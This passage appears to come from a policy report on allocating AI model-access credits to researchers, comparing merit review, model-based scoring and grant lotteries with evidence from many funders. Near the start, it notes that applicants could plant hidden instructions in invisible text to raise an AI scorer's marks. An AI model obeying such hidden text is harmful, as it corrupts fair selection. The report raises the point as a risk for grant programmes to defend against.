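If the best model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, the gain from using it can be estimated from its correlation with their scores, which is 0.19. The correlation of 0.24 between reviewers means that each one's scores have a correlation of √0.24, or 0.49, with the quality they are all trying to judge. The model's correlation with that quality is then 0.19 / 0.49, or 0.39. With 150 places for 1,000 applicants, using one human reviewer would give a gain of 0.76 standard deviations, and using the model would give 0.60. The same calculation with panel members' scores gives the model a gain of 0.35.

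Even the lower figure is an improvement over a full lottery, which gains nothing. At a dollar per application, scoring all 1,000 would cost less than $7 per award, compared with $500 for the human reviews in the earlier example. The cost of review is therefore no longer a good enough reason to ignore merit when awarding small credit grants. To rely on the scores, though, the developer also has to believe that they will remain useful once applicants know what produces them.

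The British results may not hold when applicants expect a model to do the scoring, because those applicants had written for human readers. An applicant can run a draft through a similar model and revise it until the score stops rising, which nobody could do a hundred times with a human panel. This costs a few dollars and may not improve the research. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in invisible text. A program can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it can't remove ordinary persuasive writing that raises the model's score.

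A single model also makes the same kinds of mistake on every application. If it undervalues unfamiliar methods, it puts everyone who uses them at a disadvantage, and scoring each proposal ten times won't correct the error. Human reviewers have partly different blind spots, and a draw doesn't favor any method. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better because they don't shut out the same kind of work every time.

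Boudreau sees filtering as a promising use of automation. A developer could have a model flag the weakest applications, ask a person to check them, and hold a draw among the rest. Applicants would then have little reason to tune their proposals beyond what they need to pass. The developer should also have people read a random sample of the applications the model passes, since checking only the flagged ones would not show which weak applications it missed.

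### AI safety funding

There appear to be no public estimates of how much reviewers agree, or how well their scores predict results, in AI safety funding or in programmes that allocate model access.

NeurIPS is the closest substitute because it covers much of the same research and probably draws on many of the same experts. But its reviewers see finished papers, while a reviewer of credit applications may have a few hundred words about work not yet done. Boudreau expects experts to disagree most at the edge of a field, where they share the fewest standards, and much of AI safety is still at that stage. However, an open call for free credits probably attracts many hopeless applications, which widen the range of quality and should make reviewers look more reliable than they would on a shortlist.

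A programme could measure agreement with little extra reviewing by copying the NeurIPS design. If the Alignment Project had sent 80 of its 800 first-round applications to a second set of reviewers, it could have estimated the correlation between the two sets of scores to within about 0.2. A developer with 2,000 applications a month could do the same with 200 of them and estimate the correlation to within about 0.12.

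Testing whether reviewers predict results takes longer and requires selecting some applicants at random. If a developer gave a few dozen places by lottery to applicants from across the whole range of scores, it could later compare what high and low scorers did with the same access. Range restriction would no longer be a problem, because low scorers would have had access too. A few dozen projects would reveal only a large difference, but credits are cheap enough that the developer could repeat this every round.

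## Bias and gatekeeping in merit review

Random disagreement among reviewers doesn't disadvantage any particular group of applicants, but a bias the reviewers share hurts the same applicants every time. Adding reviewers can even lower those applicants' chances of getting access.

Averaging more reviews can help a programme choose better projects overall while lowering the chances of a group that reviewers are biased against. Suppose a programme accepts the top 15 per cent of applications, one review has a reliability of 0.2, and reviewers mark down one small group by half a standard deviation of true quality. If the group is as good as everyone else, its members have a 10.4 per cent chance of acceptance with one review, compared with 15 per cent for other applicants. Their chance falls to 8.2 per cent when the programme averages four reviews and to 6.9 per cent with sixteen. Averaging reduces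 the random errors that sometimes got these applicants accepted, but it leaves the penalty in place.

The size of the penalty here is an assumption. Real penalties are hard to measure because groups of applicants also differ in training, topics and resources.

### Race in US health funding

Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues (2011), in *Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards*, examined 83,188 applications for NIH's main research grant from 2000 to 2006. White applicants won funding 29.3 per cent of the time, and Black applicants were 13.2 percentage points less likely to win it. Controlling for education, training, earlier grants, publications and employer reduced the gap to 10.4 points. NIH funded applications with strong scores at similar rates whatever the applicant's race, so most of the gap must have arisen earlier, during review.

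A gap that remains after statistical controls may reflect something the controls missed. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* (Ginther, Basner and colleagues, 2018) found that the gap narrowed when the analysis used fuller publication records from applicants' CVs.

Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, examined 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 to find the stages at which a racial gap in award rates arises. Black scientists won awards for 10.7 per cent of their applications and white scientists for 17.7 per cent. Review panels discussed only the better-rated 55 per cent of applications, and those from Black scientists reached discussion about three-quarters as often as those from white scientists. When panels did discuss applications from Black scientists, they gave them worse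 scores on average.

Topic choice also accounted for over a fifth of the funding gap. Hoppe and colleagues used software to sort the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Success rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for a topic concerning ovaries and fertility to 28.7 per cent for one concerning smell. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, and six of those had below-average success rates. Many concerned health disparities or work with patients.

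This could happen even if reviewers don't look down on such topics. Success rates for major grants at NIH's separate institutes range from about 10 to nearly 30 per cent. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, cite follow-up work that attributes most of the topic effect to these differences. Unprejudiced reviewers would therefore still have produced much of that part of the gap. A developer's list of priority topics could have a similar effect on applicants for credits.

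### Changing the name and hiding it

An experiment can separate the effect of an applicant's identity from the other factors that usually accompany it. In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used 48 real NIH proposals, half of which had been funded on the first attempt. They replaced the applicants' names with invented names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They then paid 412 scientists $300 each to review three proposals, without telling them about the changed names.

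The applicant's name made no detectable difference to the scores, which run from 1 (best) to 9. Forscher and colleagues also ruled out a bias of half a point or more. They then repeated the analysis in 4,536 ways, because other researchers might have analysed the data differently. Of the estimates that tested for a bias in favour of white or male applicants, 99.7 per cent showed no significant bias.

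This is strong evidence against a large effect of names in first-round reviews, but half a point is a fairly generous limit. Among the applications that panels discussed in Hoppe and colleagues' data, the average gap between Black and white scientists' scores was only about 0.3 points on the same scale, so a name effect of that size would have fallen within the limit. The reviewers also knew they were in a study, had a lighter workload than usual and never met as a panel.

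An NIH experiment tested whether hiding applicants' identities changed their scores. Nakamura and colleagues used 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar original scores, and another 400 randomly chosen from white applicants. Three new reviewers read each application as submitted, and three others read a version without names or institutions. In the matched set, white applicants scored 0.20 standard deviations better than Black applicants in the ordinary format and 0.10 better in the redacted one. The gap narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse in the redacted format, while Black applicants' scores didn't change.

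The main test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so the halving may be due to chance. The matching may also explain part of the original gap. White applicants as a whole had better scores than those in the matched sample, so some in the sample had probably been unlucky in their first review and did better when new reviewers read their work.

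The two experiments are easier to reconcile if reviewers respond more to reputation than to race itself. Forscher and colleagues' invented applicants had no reputation, whatever race their names suggested. Real white applicants may more often have a famous name or institution behind them, and redaction removes that advantage.

William Cox, who worked on the changed-names experiment, offers a reason it found no bias in UW–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*. He says people are less likely to show bias when they have plenty of information, take their time and must account for their judgements. NIH's long written reviews meet those conditions. A reviewer who spends five minutes on an application for $1,000 in credits probably meets none of them, so the result may not carry over to small access programmes.

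### Judging the scientist or the science

In 2014 Canada's national health research funder split its grants into two programmes, which created a natural experiment. Reviewers in one programme based 75 per cent of the score on the proposed ideas and methods, while those in the other based 75 per cent of the first-stage score on the applicant's leadership, productivity and past contributions. Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019), in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, compared results from the new and older programmes, using a total of 23,918 applications.

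"Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?", a 2019 study of grant applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, compared women's and men's chances of funding after adjusting for age and field. Women's chances were 0.9 percentage points lower both in the older programmes and in the new programme where reviewers judged the science. Where reviewers judged the scientist, the gap was 4.0 points, which is large when only about 16 per cent of all applications succeeded.

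Researchers partly chose which programme to enter, and the study had no publication records, so some of the gap could reflect men who applied having published more. The funder later told reviewers to take training on unconscious bias and guaranteed that a proportional number of women would pass the first stage. Men and women then had equal success rates, according to an earlier version of the study, *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). Because the funder made both changes at once, this result doesn't show whether the training had any effect.

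Research elsewhere mostly fits the Canadian pattern. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, women and men have similar success rates in most studies unless the review concentrates on the researcher. Across 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation, women received lower scores, but *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* attributes part of the difference to field and institution. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, however, women scored better than men on proposals with weaknesses.

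Programmes that allocate model access, such as Anthropic's AI for Science, could ask applicants for less information about themselves. For a small credit grant, a reviewer could judge the research plan first, then look at the CV only to check that the applicant can carry it out.

### Famous authors and institutions

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested how authors' prestige affected reviews at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Nearly all of the 500 papers had four reviewers each, two who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. The study used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of the same measured quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review from a reviewer who saw the names by 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for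 an author from a top university and 2.10 for one from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). These multipliers would raise a 30 per cent chance of a favourable review to 41, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

Those figures may be too high. The blind reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38 with one another, so even the average of two is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors write somewhat better papers, fame will seem to give them an advantage that measured quality doesn't explain, even when no reviewer looks at the names. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines how tests for bias behave when blind scores are noisy and traits such as fame are correlated with quality.

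Another experiment, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal the same invented manuscript, but showed only some of them the names on it. The names were those of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers who finished, those who saw the names judged the manuscript significantly more favourably. All of them read the same text, so its quality can't explain the difference.

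Reputation is also useful evidence. If a 300-word application contains little information, a reviewer might reasonably expect more from a laboratory that has finished ten similar projects. But the best-known laboratories are the most likely to get access without the programme, so favouring them could make the programme less valuable even if it improved the quality of the winning projects.

### New ideas and established figures

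Reviewers can also be biased against an idea without knowing who proposed it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) reports an experiment within a medical school's grant competition. The researchers randomly assigned 15 anonymous proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

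The second result, that specialists give lower scores, is convincing because assignment was random and the same proposal went to both near and distant experts. Specialists probably see more of the flaws. In a programme that ranks several fields together, an applicant from a small field whose reviewers are all specialists could lose to a weaker applicant whose reviewers know less. The penalty for novelty is harder to interpret, because some of the novel proposals may have deserved low scores, and the scores alone can't show how the projects would have turned out.

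Research on frontier models is often novel, since the models are often only months old. If reviewers are as wary of novelty here as they are in other fields, ranking would favour another benchmark in an established style over an experiment nobody has tried. This wariness gives some support to Avin's simulation, in which a panel couldn't see projects far from earlier work.

Leading scientists can affect which ideas get attention without reviewing anything. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while the number of papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8 per cent. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to be highly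 cited.

Outsiders had apparently stayed away from good questions while the leader was alive. Few of these leaders were running journals or sitting on funding panels when they died, so personal vetoes probably explain little of their absence. Newcomers may have expected a cold reception from the leader's circle, or thought the field had no room for them. A lottery for model access would help only those who still applied.

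Gatekeeping is more direct where officials can overrule reviewers. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova et al., 2025) analysed 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan, in which anonymous experts scored the proposals and panels of local science managers made the final decisions. The scores explained little of who won, and organisational closeness to the decision-makers mattered most. The study covers only one competition in one country, but developers that keep sole discretion over their awards have a similar final stage, and they have an interest in who studies their products.

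### Small differences that grow

Bias in one round would matter less if applicants could start afresh in the next. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested whether they can. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of past success to bring more success. They compared applicants with nearly the same scores, just above and just below the funding line, for a €250,000 Dutch grant for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates.

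Over the next eight years, the near-winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near-losers, not counting the original award. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent did, compared with 19 per cent of near-losers). But their publications and citations showed no jump at the funding line, so better research doesn't seem to explain their later success.

Part of the gap arose because fewer near-losers applied for the mid-career grant. Of the near-winners, 59 per cent applied and 26 per cent won. Of the near-losers, 40 per cent applied and 10 per cent won. If the near-losers had applied as often as the near-winners and their success rate per applicant had stayed the same, about 15 per cent would have won, closing nearly a third of the gap.

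The advantage of winning a grant doesn't always last. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant received $0.29 million less NIH funding each over the next five years than those who narrowly won one, but the difference disappeared in the five years after that.

A $1,000 credit grant can produce the pilot results that make the next application convincing, though it won't shape a career the way the Dutch award can. Some programmes, such as the UK's Sovereign AI call, explicitly ask for experience. Under such a rule, researchers who get access first have an advantage later, whether they got it through merit, favouritism or luck.

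### Whether merit review can be repaired

Defenders of merit review can answer that these faults come from how funders run it and that funders can correct them, most obviously by hiding applicants' identities. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* reports that this bias fell at a young investigator award after first-round reviewers stopped seeing identities in 2021. The study compared different years, so other changes may have contributed.

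In the best-known example, the managers of the Hubble Space Telescope began requiring astronomers to write their proposals anonymously in 2018. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Results in More Impartial Telescope Time Allocation*, found that men had usually had the higher success rate before the change. In the first anonymous round, women succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time and men 8.0 per cent. Only about 40 proposals won, so one or two decisions could have reversed the order. The change is still more persuasive than that round would be alone, because it followed a long run of rounds that favoured men.

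Under Hubble's rule, applicants anonymize their own proposals and only have to avoid phrases such as "our previous observations". Nakamura and colleagues' staff instead redacted NIH applications after they were written, spending two to eight hours on each and another two to four checking it, which is longer than many reviews take.

Anonymity also fails fairly often. NIH reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6 per cent of reviews of redacted applications. The rate was 26.6 per cent for the randomly chosen white applicants and 18.9 per cent for Black applicants, so applicants with the most recognisable work kept more of their advantage. In a small field such as interpretability, where a few groups have distinctive methods, reviewers would probably identify applicants more often.

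A developer can't hide applicants' identities from everyone, because someone has to confirm them and check for misuse. But it can have scientific reviewers rank anonymous plans and other staff vet the likely winners. Hubble's panels similarly look at a team's qualifications only after ranking the science. Anonymity doesn't stop reviewers from penalising novel ideas, though, as Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators did with proposals that were already anonymous.

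Another remedy is to have applicants review one another's proposals instead of leaving the decision to a small panel. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Peer Review Enhanced with Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning*, tried this at the European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile. The applicants behind 172 proposals each reviewed eight others, while the usual panels judged the same proposals. The applicants' judgments matched the panels' about as closely as panel members' judgments match one another. The observatory later adopted the method for proposals requesting less telescope time.

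Having applicants review one another's proposals solves the shortage of reviewers, because each application adds a reviewer. It also gives newcomers a say, which makes it harder for one school of thought to control the outcome. But if most applicants are prejudiced against a topic, their average scores will reflect that. The rankings in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial were unstable, which suggests that the method doesn't eliminate random error either.

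Applicants who review one another might also mark down their rivals. In a large pool, they would gain almost nothing by doing so. If 1,000 people apply for 150 places, knocking out one winner frees a single place for 850 others. Applicants have a real incentive to do it when twelve of them compete for four places, because only eight others are in line for the freed place. Having applicants review one another would therefore suit a large round of credits better than a handful of places with deep access, where applicants may also not want competitors to read their plans.

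### Bias that a lottery leaves in place

Everyone entered in a lottery can have the same chance, but biased review can still affect who is entered. The example from the beginning of the section shows how much this matters. Reviewers mark one group down by half a standard deviation, and other applicants have a 15 per cent chance under every rule. The tie-break lottery accepts the top 10 per cent outright and selects half of the next 10 per cent at random, while the threshold lottery admits 60 per cent to the draw.

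| Rule | Group's chance with one review | Group's chance with four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Merit review | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| Tie-break lottery | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Threshold lottery | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| Full lottery | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The tie-break lottery hardly helps, because nearly all of the penalty takes effect before the draw. The threshold lottery removes about half of the disadvantage, since an applicant who clears the bar comfortably can score half a standard deviation lower and still pass. It would remove less with a stricter pass mark. Reviewers who dislike an unfamiliar method can also call it "not good enough", and a yes-or-no decision provides less evidence of this bias than a score does.

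Only the full lottery eliminates the penalty, and only among people who apply. Ginther and colleagues calculated that Black scientists would have received 337 grants instead of 185 if they had won as often as white scientists, and a full lottery would have come close to that. But Black scientists submitted 1.4 per cent of the applications, so they would still have received only about 1.4 per cent of the grants.

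Women also apply for fewer grants than men and ask for less money, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. A draw can't make anyone apply, but changing the selection rule may affect who does. Women's share of applicants rose under the German teaching fund's lottery-first rule.

Eligibility rules exclude some researchers before selection begins. If OpenAI's Researcher Access Program replaced its reviewers with a lottery, people without a suitable institution or outside the countries it serves would still be ineligible. A programme that admits only certain topics would likewise exclude researchers working on other topics, even if it drew names fairly.

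Lotteries don't stop advantages from accumulating either. Researchers who win access by lot gain pilot results and a line on their CV, just as merit winners do, and a later panel may reward them for both. Over many rounds, a lottery would spread these advantages more widely than a panel that keeps choosing the same laboratories, and limiting re-entry by recent winners would spread them faster. A developer could also tell losing applicants plainly that the result doesn't reflect the quality of their work, so that fewer of them give up.

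## Grant lotteries run by research funders

In several funders' lotteries, more applicants are rejected by reviewers than lose the draw. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major government funder to award grants by lot. Of the 394 applications it received for these grants up to 2019, its panels rejected 308, and only 30 lost the draw. Schemes like this show how a draw works after screening, but they are a poor guide to what would happen in a lottery without screening.

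### Where chance enters

The New Zealand scheme, Explorer Grants, gives NZ$150,000 over up to two years for health research that is too speculative for the council's other programmes. It accounts for about 2 per cent of the council's spending. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Applicants write six pages, and the panel doesn't see their names. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. An application needs two yes votes to enter the pool. Staff then give each application in the pool a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them in that order until the money runs out.

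The odds in this draw have varied a lot. In 2013, 17 applications passed and three won. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every application that passed, so none lost in the draw. Over the seven rounds, 22 per cent of applications passed and 14 per cent won. A lottery with those proportions keeps about 85 per cent of the gain from full merit review, according to the earlier formula, provided that yes-or-no votes are as reliable as scores.

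The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses both a jury and a lottery to award grants in its 1000 Ideas programme, which offers up to about €175,000 for two years of early, risky research. According to *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal, and an international jury reads roughly the best quarter in full. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and judges a wider group worthy of funding. The board then draws about the same number of winners from the wider group, using sealed letters. Winners never learn whether they were chosen by the jury or by lot, so a grant won by lot carries the same prestige as any other.

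The Volkswagen Foundation ran a similar scheme, Experiment!, for bold ideas in the natural and life sciences and engineering. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), summarising a talk by foundation programme director Ulrike Bischler, reports that the scheme received more than 5,000 applications and made 183 grants between 2013 and about 2020. In the programme's later form, staff shortlisted proposals and an outside jury sorted them without seeing names. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, the jury chose the best 15 to 20. Staff then put every eligible proposal, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew an equal number.

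The foundation kept the jury's favourites in the draw so that the drawn group would be a fair sample of all the proposals the jury found acceptable. It could then compare the jury's choices with a random selection from the same pool.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance least. Its panels draw lots only when they can't separate applications near the funding line. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that this happened for 8 of 134 applications, or 6 per cent. With so few cases, the draw can't have had much effect on who won fellowships.

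Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has used a lottery since 2023 in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme. It funds the top band of proposals automatically, draws lots among the next band and rejects the rest. The German teaching fund Freiraum instead draws lots before anyone reviews a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues note that the Danish Villum Foundation now works in much the same way.

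| Scheme | Grant | Published numbers | What enters the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Explorer Grants | NZ$150,000 | 56 of 394 funded | Applications with at least two of three yes votes |
| Volkswagen Experiment! | Small grants for bold ideas | 183 of more than 5,000 funded | Everything the jury finds fundable, including its favourites |
| Swiss fellowships | Research fellowships | Draw used for 8 of 134 applications | Near-ties at the funding line |
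| Austrian 1000 Ideas | Up to about €175,000 | 107 of 1,135 funded | Worthy proposals that the jury didn't recommend for immediate funding |
| NERC Pushing the Frontiers | Research project grants | 112 of 606 funded | The band below the top one |
| British Academy Small Research Grants | Up to £10,000 | About 27% funded | The 60% or so that pass a quality check |
| German Freiraum | Up to €400,000 | 152 of 5,792 eligible entries funded | Every eligible entry, before review |

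Most of these grants are small or fund speculative work, and funders still award most of their money by ordinary review. The results therefore apply better to small awards of credits than to a few places with deep access.

### The British Academy trial

The British Academy's lottery is the most useful comparison for a developer making many small awards. Its Small Research Grants cover up to £10,000 of research expenses over two years. Since 2022, assessors have judged only whether an application is good enough. According to the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026*, they consider the quality of the proposal, the applicant's track record, the method, the timetable and the costs. A draw then selects from the applications that pass.

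SmartyGrants' *grants go random to beat bias* gives a success rate of 27 per cent, with around 900 applications in each round. If 60 per cent of applications pass the quality check, each applicant in the draw has a 45 per cent chance of funding. By the same formula as before, this lottery keeps only about half of merit review's gain, compared with 85 per cent in New Zealand, because its quality check is so much easier to pass. Ken Emond, the Academy's head of research awards, justified accepting that loss by saying that most applications deserved funding and that assessors had been spending a lot of time on very fine distinctions between them.

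Applications to the British Academy rose as soon as its lottery began. The first two rounds drew 1,702 applications, 32 per cent more than the year before, according to *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) puts the total rise at about 70 per cent, from around 600 applications a round to more than 1,100.

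Some of that rise might have happened anyway. If universities cut their own research budgets, more people would apply for every outside grant. To deal with this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used a difference-in-differences design, comparing applications for the small grants with those for the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships before and after the switch. If small-grant applications rose by 30 and the trend in the fellowships accounted for 10, the estimated effect of the lottery would be 20.

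The study found about 500 additional applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every demographic group it examined, and both inside and outside the Russell Group of research-intensive universities. The increase was largest among Asian and British Asian applicants, and white applicants made up a smaller share than before.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the lottery, demand for small grants would have followed demand for fellowships. That is plausible if research money in general became scarcer, but less so if money for travel and other expenses did, because people would then be more likely to seek a £10,000 grant than a fellowship. Emond works for the funder under study, although his co-authors do not. Still, an increase of this size, starting in the first year of the new rule, is hard to attribute entirely to other causes.

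What attracted the new applicants is less clear. Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that doing "something radical" had a signalling effect, and that people who once ruled themselves out had started to apply. If he is right, the publicity may have mattered as much as the odds of winning, and a developer that adopted a lottery quietly, or after many others had, might see a smaller rise in applications.

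#### More applicants or better chances

The share of awards going to Asian or Asian British researchers rose from 11 to 17 per cent. The lottery could have caused this by attracting more Asian applicants, by improving their chances once they applied, or both. Before the trial, Asian applicants submitted 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of awards, so they were about 0.83 times as likely to win as other applicants. If that ratio had stayed the same, the rise in their share of applications to 19 per cent would on its own have brought their share of awards to about 16 per cent.

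The next table repeats the calculation for other groups. Its bottom row uses interim figures from the first four rounds of the trial, reported in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

| Group | Share of applications | Share of awards | Expected share of awards if relative chances hadn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | 16% |
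| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% | 3% |
| All non-white applicants (interim) | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | 27% |

For Asian researchers, about five of the six extra percentage points come from who applied. The remaining point is too small to rely on, because the Academy rounds to whole percentages and that alone could produce it.

The interim figures suggest a larger improvement in applicants' chances, which accounts for almost half of the rise in awards. But they are hard to reconcile with the Academy's later figures, in which Asian and Black researchers together went from 13 to 20 per cent of awards. For both sets to be right, the other non-white groups' share of awards would have had to rise from 6 to 14 per cent, while their share of applications rose only from 9 to 12 per cent. The two releases probably cover different rounds or count people differently. The later one seems the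 better guide because it is more cautious and gives separate figures for each group.

All these figures compare applicants with one another. An individual's chance of winning may well have fallen, because nearly twice as many people now apply in each round. Unless the budget grew as fast as applications, a typical Asian applicant became less likely to win, even though Asian researchers as a group won more.

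Asian applicants still submitted 19 per cent of applications but received 17 per cent of awards. Everyone in the draw has the same chance, so this remaining gap must come from the quality check or from luck. If luck played no part, about 54 per cent of Asian applicants passed the check, compared with 61 per cent of others. The Academy could show which explanation is right by publishing pass rates for each group.

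Changes in where winners work were smaller. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, received 87 per cent of awards, up from 85 per cent. Some institutions that had rarely or never won, such as the University of Abertay and the Alan Turing Institute, now have grants, but a draw that makes hundreds of awards each year would probably reach a few such institutions by chance.

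#### What happens to those who lose

Applicants who pass the quality check but lose the draw learn that their application was fundable. Shah said early-career researchers seemed to prefer this because they could tell their departments that their application had met the quality standard. His evidence was anecdotal, but funders can give applicants this information at no cost.

An applicant who loses the Academy's draw may resubmit the same proposal only once, and it has to pass the check again. If the chance of winning each draw is 45 per cent, a proposal certain to pass both times has a 70 per cent chance of winning at least once. Nearly a third of the proposals that the Academy considers good enough would therefore run out of attempts through bad luck. The cap on resubmission keeps the assessors' workload from growing, but it would make more sense to enter these proposals directly in the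 next draw, since they would need no further review.

### Bias before the draw

NERC's results show that a draw can do little about bias in the earlier screening. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) compares four rounds of the scheme with the two schemes it replaced. Before the change, 25 per cent of white applicants won funding, against 9 per cent of applicants from other ethnic groups. Afterwards the rates were 19 and 10 per cent, so the gap narrowed from about 16 percentage points to about 9.

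Nearly all of this large apparent improvement came from a fall in the success rate of white applicants. The overall success rate fell from about 23 to 18 per cent. If every group's rate had fallen in proportion, the gap would have narrowed to about 13 points without any change in how the council treated anyone.

Luck also contributed to these results. UKRI calculated the range of results that the draw could have produced and found that the actual one was unusually favourable to applicants from ethnic minorities and to those with disabilities. A more typical draw would have left an ethnicity gap of about 12 percentage points. Only about 60 applications came from ethnic minority researchers, so a success rate of 10 per cent means roughly six grants, and one or two more or fewer would move the rate by about 2 to 3 percentage points. None of the changes in the gaps was statistically significant.

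UKRI then asked what would have happened if NERC had entered every fundable proposal in the draw, including those it funded automatically. This would still have done little to close the gaps. Assessors had disproportionately scored proposals from under-represented groups as uncompetitive, which kept those proposals out of any version of the draw (UKRI, 2025). Similarly, in the earlier example, a tie-break lottery hardly helped a group that reviewers had marked down.

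NERC also changed its scoring system and merged a scheme for new investigators into the main one, so even the small improvement might not be due to the lottery. The share of applications from ethnic minority researchers rose from 6.5 to 9.7 per cent, and it also rose at the British Academy. UKRI points out that wider efforts to increase diversity, or changes in who was eligible, could also explain the increase.

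The Volkswagen Foundation reports the opposite pattern to the British Academy's. According to Bischler, the lottery increased the number of women, early-career researchers and small subjects among the winners, although the mix of applicants stayed about the same. If so, the draw must have changed applicants' chances. The jury already judged proposals without names, so it may have been rejecting topics or styles of proposal that were more common among younger researchers. DORA's summary of the talk gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

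A lottery is therefore more likely to change who applies than who passes screening. A developer that wants to know whether its screening is biased needs to record pass rates by group, because the draw will neither reveal nor correct any bias.

### Reviewers' and applicants' time

A draw held after review saves only the last part of the reviewers' work. In Austria's 2025 round, two board members scored each of 222 proposals, and if the jury followed its usual pattern, two jurors then read each of the best 50 to 60. That makes about 550 assessments for 22 grants, or 25 per grant. The draw replaced only the final ranking of proposals the jury had already read and discussed. Jury and board members also told Vingre and colleagues that short applications had moved much of the effort from applicants to reviewers, who had to work out quickly which strange ideas made sense.

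At the British Academy, growth in applications may have used up the saving in reviewers' time. When a round grows from 600 applications to 1,100, the time spent on each has to fall by 45 per cent for the total to stay the same. A yes-or-no judgement might well be that much faster than a ranking. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but neither organisation has published figures for the hours spent reviewing. Applicants can wait more than five months for a result. The latest round closed on 5 November 2025, and the Academy promised results by 15 April 2026.

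The Volkswagen Foundation had a similar experience. Its staff still had to cut thousands of applications to a shortlist, and suitable jurors who were free were still hard to find. The draw helped the jury, which no longer had to choose among good proposals it couldn't rationally separate, but that choice came at the end of a long process.

Freiraum's lottery saved much more time because it took place before applicants wrote full proposals. Each proposal took an applicant and their collaborators about 72 hours, and the draw spared more than 5,000 people from writing one. Luebber and colleagues estimate that for every euro's worth of time spent on successful applications, people spent €6.60 worth on unsuccessful ones, and would have spent €26.70 worth without the lottery. The €26.70 figure relies on applicants' own guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal, and people who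 have just submitted an idea may overestimate their commitment to it.

Lotteries that follow a review don't seem to save applicants much time. In New Zealand, 75 per cent of the applicants Liu and colleagues surveyed said the lottery didn't change how long they spent on their application, while 16 per cent said they spent less time and 5 per cent said they spent more. The application was only six pages long but took a median of ten days.

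This result appears to contradict Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, in which a lottery makes polishing less worthwhile, but the model predicts a large reduction in effort only when many more applications enter the draw than are funded. New Zealand's panels passed 22 per cent of applications and the council funded 14 per cent, so applicants still had to beat most of their rivals to enter the draw. The British Academy would be a better test because it passes about 60 per cent and funds 27 per cent. The Academy tells applicants in its guidance that they don't need to edit their proposals "time and time again", but nobody has yet published figures on whether they have stopped.

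In Austria, only 60 per cent of winners and 48 per cent of unsuccessful applicants said they knew about the lottery when they applied. Few said it affected whether they applied or how much time they spent, and Vingre and colleagues suggest that poor awareness may be part of the reason. The lottery did save some effort on later applications. Among those who lost the draw and applied again, 17 per cent sent the same proposal and another 24 per cent made only superficial changes.

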